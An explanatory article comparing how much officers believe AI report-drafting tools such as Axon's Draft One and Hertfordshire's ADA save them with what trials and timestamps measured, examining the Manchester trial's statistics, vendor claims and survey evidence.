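# Why people misjudge how much AI tools help them: perceived and measured performance in policing and other professions

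## What the gap is and how it can be measured

In 2024, the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, tried an AI tool for drafting reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) compared the timestamps of officers who had the tool with those of officers who did not, and found no significant time saving. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the department's officers afterwards, and 48% of those who had used the tool said it saved them time.

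The perception-performance gap is the difference between how much people believe an AI tool helps them and how much it measurably does. It matters to programmers, doctors and office workers as much as to police officers, and also to whoever pays for the tools. Ian Adams, the criminologist whose team ran the Manchester trial, warned police chiefs about the gap in RTI International's 2026 podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*. He said their staff may love a tool because they believe it saves time, even though the records show no saving.

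For time, the definition is a subtraction:

gap = believed saving − measured saving

Suppose an officer finishes a report with AI in 45 minutes and believes it would have taken an hour by hand. The believed saving is 15 minutes. If the report would actually have taken 48 minutes by hand, the real saving is 3 minutes and the gap (believed saving minus real saving) is 12 minutes. A negative gap would mean the tool helps more than its users think.

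The Manchester figures cannot go into this formula as they stand. One is a difference in minutes and the other is a share of officers, so subtracting them would be meaningless.

### Which belief, and when

People make a forecast before they do the work, and may base it on a demonstration, a sales claim or a hunch. Experts make bad forecasts too. Adams had lectured on AI report writing for at least two years and expected it to save time. He said he was "as shocked as anybody" at the trial's result.

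A retrospective estimate is made after the work by someone who has used the tool. It is much better evidence than a forecast on some points, such as which part of the job the tool took over or how tiresome it was to use. But to estimate the minutes saved, the user still has to guess how long the same work would have taken without the tool. If people's forecasts are too high but their retrospective estimates match the measured figure, experience is correcting the error. If their retrospective estimates are also too high, more practice may not correct it. To find out, researchers have to ask people both before and after the work, as the evaluation group METR did with software developers in 2025.

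Researchers also need to ask about speed and quality separately. Manchester's supervisors thought that the tool made reports better, more complete and more efficient to write, but timestamps can test only the efficiency. To test quality and completeness, researchers need some agreement on what a good report is, and readers who judge reports without knowing which ones AI helped to write (blind review). Fluent prose is a poor guide to a report's quality. Adams remarked on the podcast that he had yet to see an officer get into trouble under cross-examination over a misspelled word, whereas wrong or missing facts often cause trouble.

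Effort is also distinct from time. Correcting a draft may take as long as writing one but feel easier, and some officers who say "it saved me time" may mean that the work felt easier.

### The time that nobody observes

To know how much time an AI tool saved on one report, an officer would need to know how many minutes the report took with AI and how many it would have taken the same officer without it. The officer can time the first but not the second, which is called the counterfactual time, because the officer wrote the report only once. Writing it again without AI would not help much. The officer would already have the events in order and many of the sentences worked out, so the second attempt would be easier.

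The user therefore has to imagine how long the report would have taken without the tool, probably by thinking of other reports. This comparison is unreliable when writing times vary widely. In Manchester's historical records, Adams and colleagues found a mean writing time of about 55 minutes and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 47. With that much variation, an officer could hardly notice a saving of five or ten minutes. In the example above, the officer was right about the 45 minutes, and all 12 minutes of error came from the imagined hour.

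A randomised controlled trial estimates the missing number indirectly. Researchers decide by chance who receives the tool, so the two groups should be alike on average in experience, typing speed and the kinds of calls they attend. The average time in the group without AI can then serve as an estimate of how long the AI group would have taken without it. If officers chose for themselves, the faster writers might volunteer, and researchers would mistake their speed for an effect of the tool.

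Let Y(0) be the minutes a report takes without AI and Y(1) the minutes it takes with AI. Every report has both values in principle, but researchers observe only one, so they can't calculate the saving on a single report, Y(0) − Y(1). They can still estimate the average of Y(0) minus the average of Y(1), because the group working without AI supplies the first average and the group working with AI supplies the second.

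That difference is still an estimate, because one group can by chance get more of the long, complicated incidents. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain chance makes the estimate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes the interval as the range of effect sizes that are more compatible with the data than those outside it, provided the statistical model is correct. Over many valid studies, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect, but this doesn't mean that one particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

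Suppose a trial finds an average saving of 4 minutes, with an interval from a loss of 6 minutes to a saving of 14. The users believe they save 15 minutes on average. Ignoring any uncertainty about the beliefs, the data are compatible with a gap of 1 to 21 minutes, so the users look too optimistic. If a smaller trial found the same average but with an interval from a loss of 20 minutes to a saving of 28, the gap could be anywhere from minus 13 to 35 minutes, and it would be unclear whether the users were wrong.

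Researchers would describe both results as "no significant saving", which means only that the interval includes zero. Greenland and colleagues consider it a mistake to read such a result as showing no effect. This applies to the Manchester result, where the main estimate had a wide interval. Adams said on the podcast that the tool "didn't save any time", a stronger claim than that estimate alone can support.

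### Half can gain while the average stays at zero

Even a precisely measured average of zero would not prove that the officers who reported a saving were mistaken, because the tool could have saved some officers time and slowed others down.

| | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, five officers | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| World A, the other five | 44 | 56 | −12 |
| World B, five officers | 56 | 56 | 0 |
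| World B, the other five | 44 | 44 | 0 |

Suppose five officers in each world say that AI saved them time. In world A they are right, because they are the five who saved 12 minutes, but in world B they are wrong. A trial that compares groups cannot distinguish the two worlds, however large it is. In both worlds, with or without AI, half the people take 44 minutes and half take 56, so the average is always 50 minutes and the spread is the same.

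Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, set out the general problem for medical treatments with a yes-or-no outcome. For report writing, the outcome could be finishing within 50 minutes. Call the share who manage it without AI p₀ and the share who manage it with AI p₁. The share π who would manage it with AI and fail without it is then subject only to these limits:

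max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ π ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

In the invented example, p₀ and p₁ are both one half, so π can lie anywhere from zero (world B) to one half (world A). Adding participants would make the estimates of p₀ and p₁ more precise but would not narrow that range.

On the podcast, Adams called the belief of officers in the Manchester survey "empirically not true" and attributed it to confirmation bias, the habit of finding what one hopes to find. Adams may well be right, but an average effect near zero doesn't show that every officer was mistaken, since gains for some may have offset losses for others.

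To separate real gains from error, researchers need data on the same people with and without the tool. The easiest way to get it is to link each officer's survey answer to that officer's timestamps from before and after the tool arrived. Officers who never had the tool serve as a check on other changes over the same months. If the officers who report a saving sped up and their colleagues did not, they probably noticed a real change. But an officer who happened to get simple calls after the tool arrived would show a false gain in the records, and might sincerely report one.

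A stronger design randomly assigns each report to be written with or without AI, so that each officer's AI-assisted reports can be compared with the same officer's unaided ones. *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit”*, a paper on predicting who benefits from a treatment, says that some crossover studies, in which the same person tries both conditions, make it possible to observe individual benefit directly, but only under strong assumptions. One such assumption here would be that using the tool on Monday does not affect how the officer writes without it on Tuesday.

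One officer's saving is also hard to estimate precisely. If that officer's times vary as widely as Manchester's records do overall, twenty reports with the tool and twenty without would leave a margin of about 29 minutes on either side of the estimated saving. Comparing groups of officers or types of incident, chosen before anyone looks at the results, is more realistic than judging each officer.

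### From body-camera recording to signed report

Manchester tested Draft One, a product of Axon, the company that dominates the American market for police body cameras. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, write that hundreds of US police departments already use it. Some other products start from facts that the officer types or from a spoken interview, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo. Draft One normally starts from the recording. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lays out most of the sequence:

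1. The officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically, and software turns it into a transcript. About five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length, from around 200 words up to 800.
3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them. The guide, dated May 2026, lists these suggestions among its updates, so the Manchester officers of 2024 presumably worked without them.
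4. Axon's system sends this material to a large language model, a program that composes text by predicting one word after another, together with instructions that the officer does not see. An Axon executive whom Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes called them a "law enforcement layer". They tell the model what a good report looks like, what to include or leave out, and when to ask the officer for more.
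5. The model produces a draft narrative, by default in the first person, with bracketed gaps where the audio did not supply the necessary information.
6. The officer accepts or discards the draft, corrects it, fills the gaps and adds whatever nobody said aloud. The digital-rights group EFF found in 2025 that Draft One processed the dialogue and not the video, so a clenched fist would get into the report only if somebody mentioned it or the officer wrote it in.
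7. The officer types his or her name under a statement, which departments can reword. The default version affirms that the officer has reviewed the report in detail, believes it accurate and is willing to testify to its accuracy.
8. A supervisor reviews the report and approves it or sends it back. Where the department keeps its reports in another company's system, the officer first copies the narrative across.

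Choosing recordings, responding to suggestions and correcting the AI's draft are new tasks, so the tool saves time overall only if it reduces writing time by more than these tasks add. That balance can also change as the product does. Draft One used OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, and newer models have long since surpassed it, so timings from that year may not apply to later versions.

According to Adams, a draft depends on the underlying data, the vendor's hidden instructions and the model itself, and the officer and the department can inspect only the data. An officer who finds a strange sentence in a draft can therefore check it against the recording but cannot find out which instruction prompted it.

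Fradella and White explain that police reports guide charging decisions and plea negotiations. Because nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, the outcome of a case often depends mainly on the report. Stanley notes that in minor cases, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges often have no other account except the defendant's.

If a case does go to trial, the officer may testify months or years after the event. Officers typically rely on the report for the details, and the lawyers can compare the testimony with it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, said on the RTI International podcast that one of the worst things that could happen would be for an officer under cross-examination to disown a signed report because the AI wrote it.

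## Police report writing: what the timestamps showed and what officers believed

In the podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, Adams told Phillips that Manchester's police department contacted him because it wanted to know whether Draft One worked before spending a six-figure sum on it. The trial measured speed because that was Axon's main selling point.

### Six weeks, 85 officers

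Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual for about six weeks, starting in May 2024. They excluded officers who opted out, recruits in training and anyone on extended leave. The groups were similar, but 40% of the AI group worked the day shift, compared with 26% of the control group, and the AI group had slightly longer service. Differences of that size are unsurprising with so few people.

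Officers in the AI group watched a 17-minute training video at roll call. In the video, they were told to check every draft carefully and to describe aloud what they saw and did, so the body camera would record it. They were also told to open the report in the department's records system before asking Draft One for a narrative, because the researchers planned to take their timing data from that system.

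The trial had a single outcome, the number of minutes between opening a new report and sending it to a supervisor for review. The officers submitted 755 reports, or about nine each.

The team pre-registered its analysis, meaning that it committed to a hypothesis and a method before collecting data and could not pick a flattering method afterwards. In simplified form, the model was:

minutes = γ₀ + γ₁ × AI + officer + remainder

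Here γ₀ is the average time without the tool. AI equals 1 for an officer in the AI group and 0 for anyone else, so γ₁ is the effect of having the tool. The officer term, which makes this a mixed-effects model, accounts for some officers always writing slowly. Without it, the model would treat nine reports from one slow officer as nine independent pieces of evidence about the tool.

### What the estimates rule out

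Officers without the tool averaged 111 minutes per report, and officers with it averaged 29.7 minutes less. The standard error (a measure of how far chance could move the estimate) was 39.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, therefore runs from a saving of 107 minutes to an increase of 48. Axon was advertising an 82% saving, which would be 91 minutes here, so the trial's main result can't rule out the company's claim.

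The team had expected much better precision. It assumed a standard deviation of 47 minutes, based on the department's historical records, and calculated that 351 reports per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-minute saving. It collected more than that and described the study as well-powered. But the standard deviation among reports by the same officer was 519 minutes, eleven times the assumed figure. With that much noise, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a saving only if the tool saved about 111 minutes per report, which was all the time an average report took.

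Nearly all of the noise came from the 38 reports with the longest recorded times. Without them, the standard deviation drops from 519 minutes to 31, and the average time without AI drops from 111 minutes to 47. To cause that much spread, at least one of the 38 must have stayed open for more than a day and a half, which is longer than anyone spent typing it.

Adams and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with such extreme values. They took the logarithm of each duration, which compares reports in percentage terms and greatly reduces the weight of one left open overnight. They also dropped the longest reports. The intervals in the table were calculated from their published estimates, and a minus sign means that reports were faster with AI.

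| Reports analysed | Change with AI, six-week trial (95% interval) | Change with AI, one year of records (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, in minutes | −29.7 (−107 to +48) | −31.0 (−113 to +51) |
| All, logged | −2% (−20% to +20%) | −7% (−21% to +10%) |
| Without the longest 5%, in minutes | +2.9 (−4.0 to +9.9) | +0.4 (−5.9 to +6.7) |
| Under four hours, in minutes | +2.1 (−6.2 to +10.3) | −0.4 (−7.4 to +6.5) |
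| Under one hour, in minutes | +0.4 (−2.9 to +3.7) | −0.8 (−3.7 to +2.1) |

The analysis using the logarithm of report time gives the most useful result. Its raw estimate is −0.023 with a standard error of 0.104, which converts to the percentages in the table. A typical report without AI took about 43 minutes on this scale, so the interval runs from roughly nine minutes saved to nine minutes added. That rules out an 82% saving by a very wide margin and also rules out a 50% saving, but not a 10% saving. This analysis was not in the pre-registered plan, which is less worrying because the durations were so obviously skewed.

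These officers filed about one and a half reports a week, so even a saving of nine minutes per report, the largest in the logged interval, would save each of them only about 13 minutes a week.

Dropping the 5% of reports that took longest narrows the intervals and gives the trial about the sensitivity its planners wanted. It is still a weaker test, because it selects reports by how long they took, which the tool might change. Suppose three reports would take 40, 50 and 70 minutes by hand, and AI cuts 15 minutes from each, to 25, 35 and 55. If the analyst keeps only reports under an hour, the group without AI loses its 70-minute report, but the AI group keeps the same report at 55 minutes. The averages are then 45 minutes without AI and about 38 with it, so a real saving of 15 minutes looks like about 7.

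The one-hour cut removed 259 of the 755 reports, about a third, so this distortion could be substantial. Cutting only the longest 5% removes fewer reports, but if the tool helped mainly with long, complicated incidents, that cut would still discard the reports on which it helped most. The AI group was 30 minutes faster before the cut and 3 minutes slower after it. Officers without the tool may have happened to leave more reports open for days, or the tool may have prevented some very long reports and the trial was too small to show it.

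The right-hand column comes from 6,084 reports over a full year, which the researchers analysed by difference-in-differences. They subtracted the change in the other group's times, from before the trial to after it began, from the change in the AI group's times over the same period. This removes any stable difference between the groups, such as the larger number of day-shift officers in the AI group, and any change that affected the whole department equally. Having eight times as many reports made the estimate in minutes little more precise, because some of the year's reports also stayed open for days. The range of possible time losses in the logged estimate narrowed somewhat, but a time saving of a fifth remained possible.

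There is therefore good evidence against a large time saving, but much weaker evidence that AI saves no time at all. The paper's title, which says that AI "does not improve" writing speed, overstates the results.

### What the clock counted

The records system logged when an officer opened and submitted a report, but not what happened in between. If an officer opened a report at 3:00, left for another call and submitted it at 4:30, the logged time would be 90 minutes, even if the writing took 40. On the RTI International podcast, Adams described officers at another agency who were so busy that they held their reports until the end of the shift. A police shooting in Manchester in the last week of the trial also took up a great deal of everyone's time.

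Random assignment should spread such interruptions evenly between the groups, but they still make the estimate noisier and any saving look smaller as a percentage. If 15 of a typical report's 43 minutes were interruptions, a 20% cut in recorded time would be a cut of about 31% in working time.

Software can exclude some of this idle time with an inactivity cut-off, which Manchester's records lacked. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes 13 authors who wrote a climate report with an AI assistant, and its time log applied a cut-off after 900 seconds of inactivity. The paper still gives the total of about 46 hours as an approximation, since the log could include some idle time and miss proofreading done elsewhere.

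Two of the training instructions may also have affected the comparison. Officers in the AI group were told to open the report before generating a narrative. If some officers in the other group drafted their account in a notebook or a separate document before opening the report, part of their writing time went uncounted, and the trial would understate the time the tool saved. The AI group's spoken summaries were extra work done before timing began, so leaving out that time would overstate the saving, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

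A small effect is plausible because the narrative is only one part of a police report. Adams told the crime analyst Asher, in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*, that Manchester's system had more than 200 text fields besides the narrative that an officer might have to fill in. Draft One did not fill them in. Many officers already used templates for common offences. Some reports begin with a phone call, so the tool has no body-camera transcript to use.

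The officers also had to correct the drafts. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who co-wrote the trial paper, said the corrections and the data entry were likely reasons for the result.

### What officers and supervisors said

Of the officers in the AI group, 48% told Boehme and colleagues that the tool saved them time. If all 42 answered, that would be 20 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 63%. The interval would be wider if fewer answered. Retellings tend to inflate the figure. For example, the technology site Techdirt wrote that "most officers" thought Draft One sped up their work, but slightly more than half of the officers who had the tool did not report saving time.

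The 48% figure also doesn't show how much time those officers thought they were saving. An officer who believed the tool saved two minutes could easily be right, but it probably didn't save anyone half an hour on a typical report.

Officers using a different drafting system did estimate their savings in minutes. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) reports an average estimate of 21.93 minutes saved per report, or 41.81% of their usual time. That implies a usual time of about 52 minutes, close to the 55 in Manchester's historical records. The estimated saving is about twice the largest saving consistent with Manchester's logged result. However, the tools were different, and the officers' estimates alone can't show whether they saved that much time.

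Supervisors thought the reports were better and quicker to write. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera* (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025) describes the finding about quality as qualitative, so it is not a measured improvement. It also came from a small group. The patrol division had 14 sergeants, three lieutenants and a captain, so at most 18 supervisors took part if the survey was limited to that division.

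Those supervisors were poorly placed to compare the groups fairly. They had the training roster, so they could tell which officers were using AI when they read the reports. Each of the three shifts also got a new lieutenant as the trial began, and these lieutenants had little experience of how the officers wrote before.

Supervisors read finished reports and do not normally watch officers write them, but they may have noticed time savings that the trial missed. The trial measured time only until an officer first submitted a report, so it left out any revisions after a sergeant sent the report back. If sergeants sent back AI-drafted reports less often, both they and the officers would have saved time. Adams and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

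### Were the officers mistaken?

Adams told Asher that the team went back to the officers' records after the survey and found a "huge gap between perception and reality". The researchers may have matched each officer's answer with that officer's times, or they may only have compared the survey's 48% with the trial's average result, which can't show which officers were wrong.

Adams did not describe such matching to Asher or on the RTI International podcast. According to the trial paper's ethics statement, participants were promised that their responses would be confidential and anonymous. If that promise covered the survey and the team kept to it strictly, matching was impossible.

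Matching would not have settled much about individual officers anyway, because each officer in the AI group wrote only about nine reports during the trial. Even without the longest 5% of times, the standard deviation of an officer's times was about 31 minutes, so an average of nine reports has a margin of error of about 20 minutes either way. Adams's results can therefore rule out a large saving for the group, but not a ten-minute saving for one officer.

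The 48% of officers who reported saving time could even have been right without anyone else losing time. At the most favorable end of the logged interval, the AI group as a whole was 20% faster. If that gain came entirely from the officers who reported a saving, each of them saved about 16 minutes on a 43-minute report. Under the same assumption, the best estimate of a 2% gain for the whole group would mean they saved about 2 minutes each.

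The survey and the trial may have covered different reports. The trial compared officers who had access to the tool with officers who did not, whether or not they used it on a particular report, and its paper doesn't give a figure for how often they used it. An officer asked whether Draft One saves time will presumably think of the reports written with it, whereas the trial's average also includes those written without it. If officers used it on half their reports, a 20% saving across all of them would mean a saving of about 36% on each one written with it. But low use can't explain the 82% claim, because officers would have had to use the tool on no more than about 13% of their reports for that claim to fit the logged result.

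Someone could probably still find out how often the officers used Draft One. According to an EFF investigation that Techdirt reprinted, Axon's software could not export a list of reports written with Draft One, but each officer's activity log showed when the officer had requested a draft. Checking these logs would take a very long time for a large department, but it would be manageable for 42 officers over six weeks.

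Officers may also have been describing how much effort the reports took rather than how much time. Barter told Proof News that Draft One involves "a lot less thinking", and that this feels like saving time. Asher compared this to taking a detour that is no faster than sitting in traffic but feels better because the car is moving. Adams thought the comparison was probably close, but acknowledged that nobody knows what causes the discrepancy.

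The best evidence for Adams's view comes from officers who never had the tool. In the survey by Boehme and colleagues, these officers did not differ significantly from those who had used it for six weeks in how useful they thought it was, or in how much they thought it improved speed and quality. Officers without the tool could only predict its effects, based on what they had heard from colleagues, from Axon or in the news. If both groups gave much the same answers, the experience of using the tool probably did little to shape users' opinions of it.

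The 48% is therefore weak evidence that the tool saved time, because those officers might well have said the same about a tool that saved none. Some of them may still have saved time.

The small size of the survey weakens this argument. With 42 officers answering in one group and 43 in the other, a difference between the groups would have to reach about 21 percentage points to be statistically significant. Using the tool could have raised or lowered officers' opinions by ten or fifteen points without producing a significant difference. Officers on the same shifts also talk to each other, so those without the tool may have heard about it from those who used it. And because there was no survey before the trial, nobody can tell whether any individual officer's opinion changed.

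Research on another police AI tool suggests that officers' opinions can be slow to respond to experience. Truleo analyses body-camera audio and rates how professionally officers speak to the public. Watts and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which officers' views of Truleo barely changed once they had used it, except that they understood it better and worried less about how supervisors would use it. In their own study of two Arizona departments, one department's software automatically emailed officers to praise them for professional conduct. Officers there considered Truleo more appropriate for their work than officers in the other department did. The praise may have improved their opinion of the software, whether or not the software improved their performance, but with only two departments, something else may explain the difference.

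Adams therefore has good reason to warn police chiefs not to treat officers' enthusiasm as a measurement. His stronger claim, that these particular officers were wrong, can't be confirmed without data that the team has not reported. Any officer who believed that Draft One halved the time a report usually took was very likely wrong, but nobody knows whether an officer who believed it saved five minutes was also wrong.

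### An old model, and few timings since

Sources disagree about which model the Manchester officers were using. Forbes reported in April 2024 that Axon had built Draft One on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to Slashdot's *Taser Company Axon Is Selling AI*. The trial paper's main text names "ChatGPT 4", but a footnote says that Axon currently uses "GPT4-mini" and is testing later models. OpenAI released a model called GPT-4o mini in July 2024, after the six-week trial ended, so the footnote may describe the product when the paper was written rather than during the trial.

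The models of late 2026 should make fewer mistakes than any of these, leaving officers less to correct. That could turn a near-zero result into a real time saving. Better models would not help with the rest of the report unless the product also filled in the data fields, and they could not write a draft when there was no recording.

No later trial has settled the question. In early 2026 Adams told Asher that his team's experiment was still the only one on this type of technology. The closest comparison is *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), which studied a different tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. According to The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, the tool turned the audio of video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements and other documents.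 In a research summary published by the ACLU, Adams gives the result as an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. That figure can't easily be combined with the Manchester result, because it comes from the first version of the tool and a witness statement is a different document from an officer's own report.

Manchester moved on to another product, PoliceNarratives.AI. After an incident, the officer works through a checklist and dictates the details, and the software drafts the report from that dictation instead of from the body-camera audio. In Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers*, Barter said the department liked it better because officers had more control over the content. The article gives no timings for the new product.

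Axon has also developed Form One, a product meant to fill in data fields such as names and addresses. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, tested an early version for seven months. Many thought it wasted time, according to emails obtained by Forbes and quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). One officer wrote that a form which used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. So police officers don't always believe that an AI tool is helping them, particularly when its errors are obvious and the task used to be short. But the officer's three minutes are also an estimate, and need checking against a clock as much as the savings that Manchester's officers reported.

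## Which minutes count: vendor figures and agency pilots

Lafayette's officers also appear in Axon's publicity. *More time for what matters* (2025) quotes one of them, Nathan Stoneking, on his first use of Draft One. He said a report would normally take 25 to 30 minutes, whereas the button "cranks something out in a few seconds". Both times may be right, but the first is for a finished report, while the button produces a draft that an officer still has to check, correct and complete.

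### Four ways to time the same report

"Time saved" can refer to the time it takes to get a first draft, the officer's time on the narrative, the officer's time on the whole report, or the time of everyone who handles it. The invented numbers in this table illustrate how much the four can differ for one tool.

| What the clock covers | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
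| First draft of the narrative | 16 | 1 | 94% |
| Finished narrative | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Whole report | 50 | 47 | 6% |
| Whole report plus everyone who handles it later | 60 | 63 | −5% |

The officer here gets a draft 15 minutes sooner but spends 14 minutes checking and correcting it, compared with 4 minutes revising a handwritten one. Choosing the recording and the settings adds 2 minutes to the rest of the report. Sergeants and prosecutors' staff spend 6 more minutes looking for the AI's mistakes and keeping track of the extra versions. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 94% saving even though the city loses time overall.

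The last row could also go the other way if sergeants returned fewer AI-assisted reports.

### The most that a faster narrative can save

A tool that only writes the narrative can only save time spent on the narrative. If the narrative takes a share s of the officer's time on a report, and the tool cuts that part by a fraction r, then:

saving on the whole report = s × r

If writing the narrative takes 40% of the time spent on a report, halving that time saves 20% of the total. Even a narrative that appeared instantly and needed no checking would save only 40%. The 40% is an example, and the true share will differ between departments and types of incident. But for Draft One to save 82% of the time on a whole report, the narrative would have to take at least 82% of that time.

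The same limit applies to claims about an officer's whole day. Techdirt's *Axon Wants Its Body Cameras To Start Writing Officers’ Reports For Them* (2024) quotes a Forbes article in which Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, reasons that if officers spend half their day on reports and Axon can halve that, it could free up 25% of their time. That figure holds only if the tool halves all reporting time. If it halves only the time spent on the narrative, and the narrative takes 40% of reporting time, it frees 10% of the day.

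### Where Axon's figures come from

The 82% figure comes from a testimonial that Sergeant Robert Younger of the Fort Collins police in Colorado gave for the product's launch in April 2024. Police Magazine covered the launch in *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). Adams told Proof News that he had suspected the number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own reports of the time they saved.

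Axon's launch material also said that agency trials had saved roughly one hour a day, much less than an 82% cut would imply. Axon said that officers can spend up to 40% of their time, or 15 hours a week, on what is essentially data entry. That is three hours a day over five shifts, so an 82% cut would save nearly two and a half hours a day. Some of the difference may come from the words "up to", and some from Draft One's default settings, which at the time excluded felonies and incidents with arrests.

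Fort Collins has since given lower figures. KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write* reports that the department found an average of 8 minutes for reports written with Draft One and 23 minutes for the others, a 65% cut. An 82% cut would have brought the average to about 4 minutes. In Security Management's *AI Meets Incident Reports*, Younger puts the reduction at about 64 to 67%, based on internal testing, at a time when about 70 officers were using the tool.

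The 15-minute difference is impressive only if the two sets of reports were alike. If officers chose when to use Draft One, they may have used it mostly for simple incidents with clear audio, which would have been quick to write up anyway. Fort Collins's 23 minutes is also short compared with Manchester, where a typical report took about 43. Fort Collins may have timed only the narrative, left out interruptions, or had shorter reports.

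Fort Collins was also an unusual customer. It was one of two agencies that piloted Draft One during development, and it met Axon weekly to discuss changes. At Younger's request, Axon added a choice of short, medium and long reports. The department also turned off one of Draft One's safeguards, which inserts an absurd paragraph that the officer must find and delete before submitting the report. Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages the product at Axon, told Police Magazine that the company wants "enough friction points" for officers to take each step seriously. A department that turns off such a safeguard will probably finish reports faster, partly because its officers can check them less carefully.

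Axon's largest figure is 2.2 million minutes saved over more than 100,000 reports, or about 22 minutes per report. It comes from a survey in which users note, among other things, whether they saved time. Axon doesn't explain how it turned those answers into minutes. When Proof News asked why independent research disagreed with the company's claims, a spokesperson cited the experiences of many agencies and repeated the 2.2 million figure. But adding up more estimates doesn't help if users misjudge how much time they save, since 100,000 officers who each overestimate by ten minutes would make the total a million minutes too high.

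The 22-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with Fort Collins, where an entire report took 23 minutes without AI. Either the surveyed users were writing much longer reports, or many of them overestimated the time they saved.

### Axon's best case

Axon has better evidence than the testimonial and the survey. In a 90-day trial at the Leon County Sheriff's Office, according to Axon, the average time fell from 24.6 minutes to 9.46, or about 61%. Campbell, California, reported a 50% reduction, Boulder reported 30 minutes saved per report among 26 officers, and Fairfax County reported 418.53 hours saved in three months. These departments differ in size and in the crimes they deal with, and it would be surprising if none of them had saved any time.

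Manchester is one department, and Adams cautioned KQED that his result was "about one outcome at one point in time". The Federation of American Scientists says savings depend on how many incidents a department handles, which types are most common and how much technology it already has.

The Fort Collins and Manchester results may be compatible if Fort Collins timed only the narrative and Manchester timed the whole report. Suppose Draft One cuts the time spent on narratives by 65%, and narratives take 30% of the time officers spend on a report. The whole report would then take about 20% less time, which is just inside the range that Manchester's main logged analysis allows.

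The tool can be worth buying even if it saves less than 82%. East Palo Alto's contract cost about $70 per camera per month in 2024. If an hour of an officer's time costs a city $60 (an assumed figure), the subscription pays for itself once it saves each officer 70 minutes a month. An officer who writes 45 reports a month would need to save less than 2 minutes on each. Manchester's officers, who wrote six or seven a month, would have needed to save about 11 minutes on each, slightly more than the largest saving in the logged analysis. The tool may therefore be worth buying for departments whose officers write many reports, even if it would not pay for itself in Manchester.

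Axon chose which departments to list, which weakens its case. By April 2025, Manchester and Anchorage had both publicly reported finding no significant time saving, and neither is on the list. Some figures are also misleadingly precise. Campbell's police captain told KQED that the tool saved about 50 hours in its first month, but that total came from what officers said. Leon County's averages look more like measurements, but we don't know how the office chose the reports or what it timed, so it's unclear whether they apply to whole reports. The agency figures make a substantial saving on the narrative plausible, at least in some departments, but they don't show that officers finish their paperwork 60% sooner.

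### Hertfordshire's extra 18.5 minutes

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird examined more of the process than Axon's figures cover. The Hertfordshire tool, Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA), works from officers' video interviews with victims of domestic abuse in non-urgent cases. Without it, the officer takes notes and writes the witness statement. ADA produces a draft statement two or three minutes after the call, along with a risk assessment and summaries for colleagues. The officer then corrects the statement, and the victim reads and signs it.

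The evaluators interviewed three officers who had used ADA, along with managers, technical staff and the developer. Most of the users said it helped them prepare statements faster. An officer with dyslexia described the time saving as "huge". Another said editing a disjointed draft of a complicated case took longer than writing the statement by hand. Officers who found writing hard tended to report the largest savings, while experienced writers spent longer correcting the drafts. A colleague who worked closely with the users but had not used ADA doubted it had saved much time.

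Some of the benefits had little to do with speed. One officer, who usually took three or four pages of notes, needed less than one page with ADA and could look at the victim more. Another had more "headspace" to think about the next question. These benefits help in an interview about domestic abuse, and they could also make the work feel faster than it is.

The language analysis helps to explain the editing. The evaluators compared 14 statements written by ADA with 8 written by people. ADA made 3.9 grammatical errors per statement, against 8.8 for people. But its statements were harder to read, scoring 53 on a standard scale of reading ease against 63 for the human ones, and the software that classified their style labelled them "academic prose" six times as often. The wording matters because a witness statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, and a defence lawyer can ask a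 victim about a word like "insidious" that the victim never used.

In two statements written from the same interview, the officer wrote that the suspect had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, while ADA wrote that he had taken it and disconnected the call. The officer gave exact dates where ADA wrote "a Sunday morning". Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought that half of ADA's text here might need rewriting. In other drafts, ADA had invented clear weather and the time of a threat. An officer can fix an awkward phrase on sight, but can only catch an invented time by remembering the interview or going back to the recording.

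The constabulary's own data on calls and paperwork gave these changes when officers used ADA:

| Type of case | Extra minutes on the call | Extra minutes of paperwork | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| No crime recorded | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| All cases combined | about 2.5 | about 16 | 18.5 |

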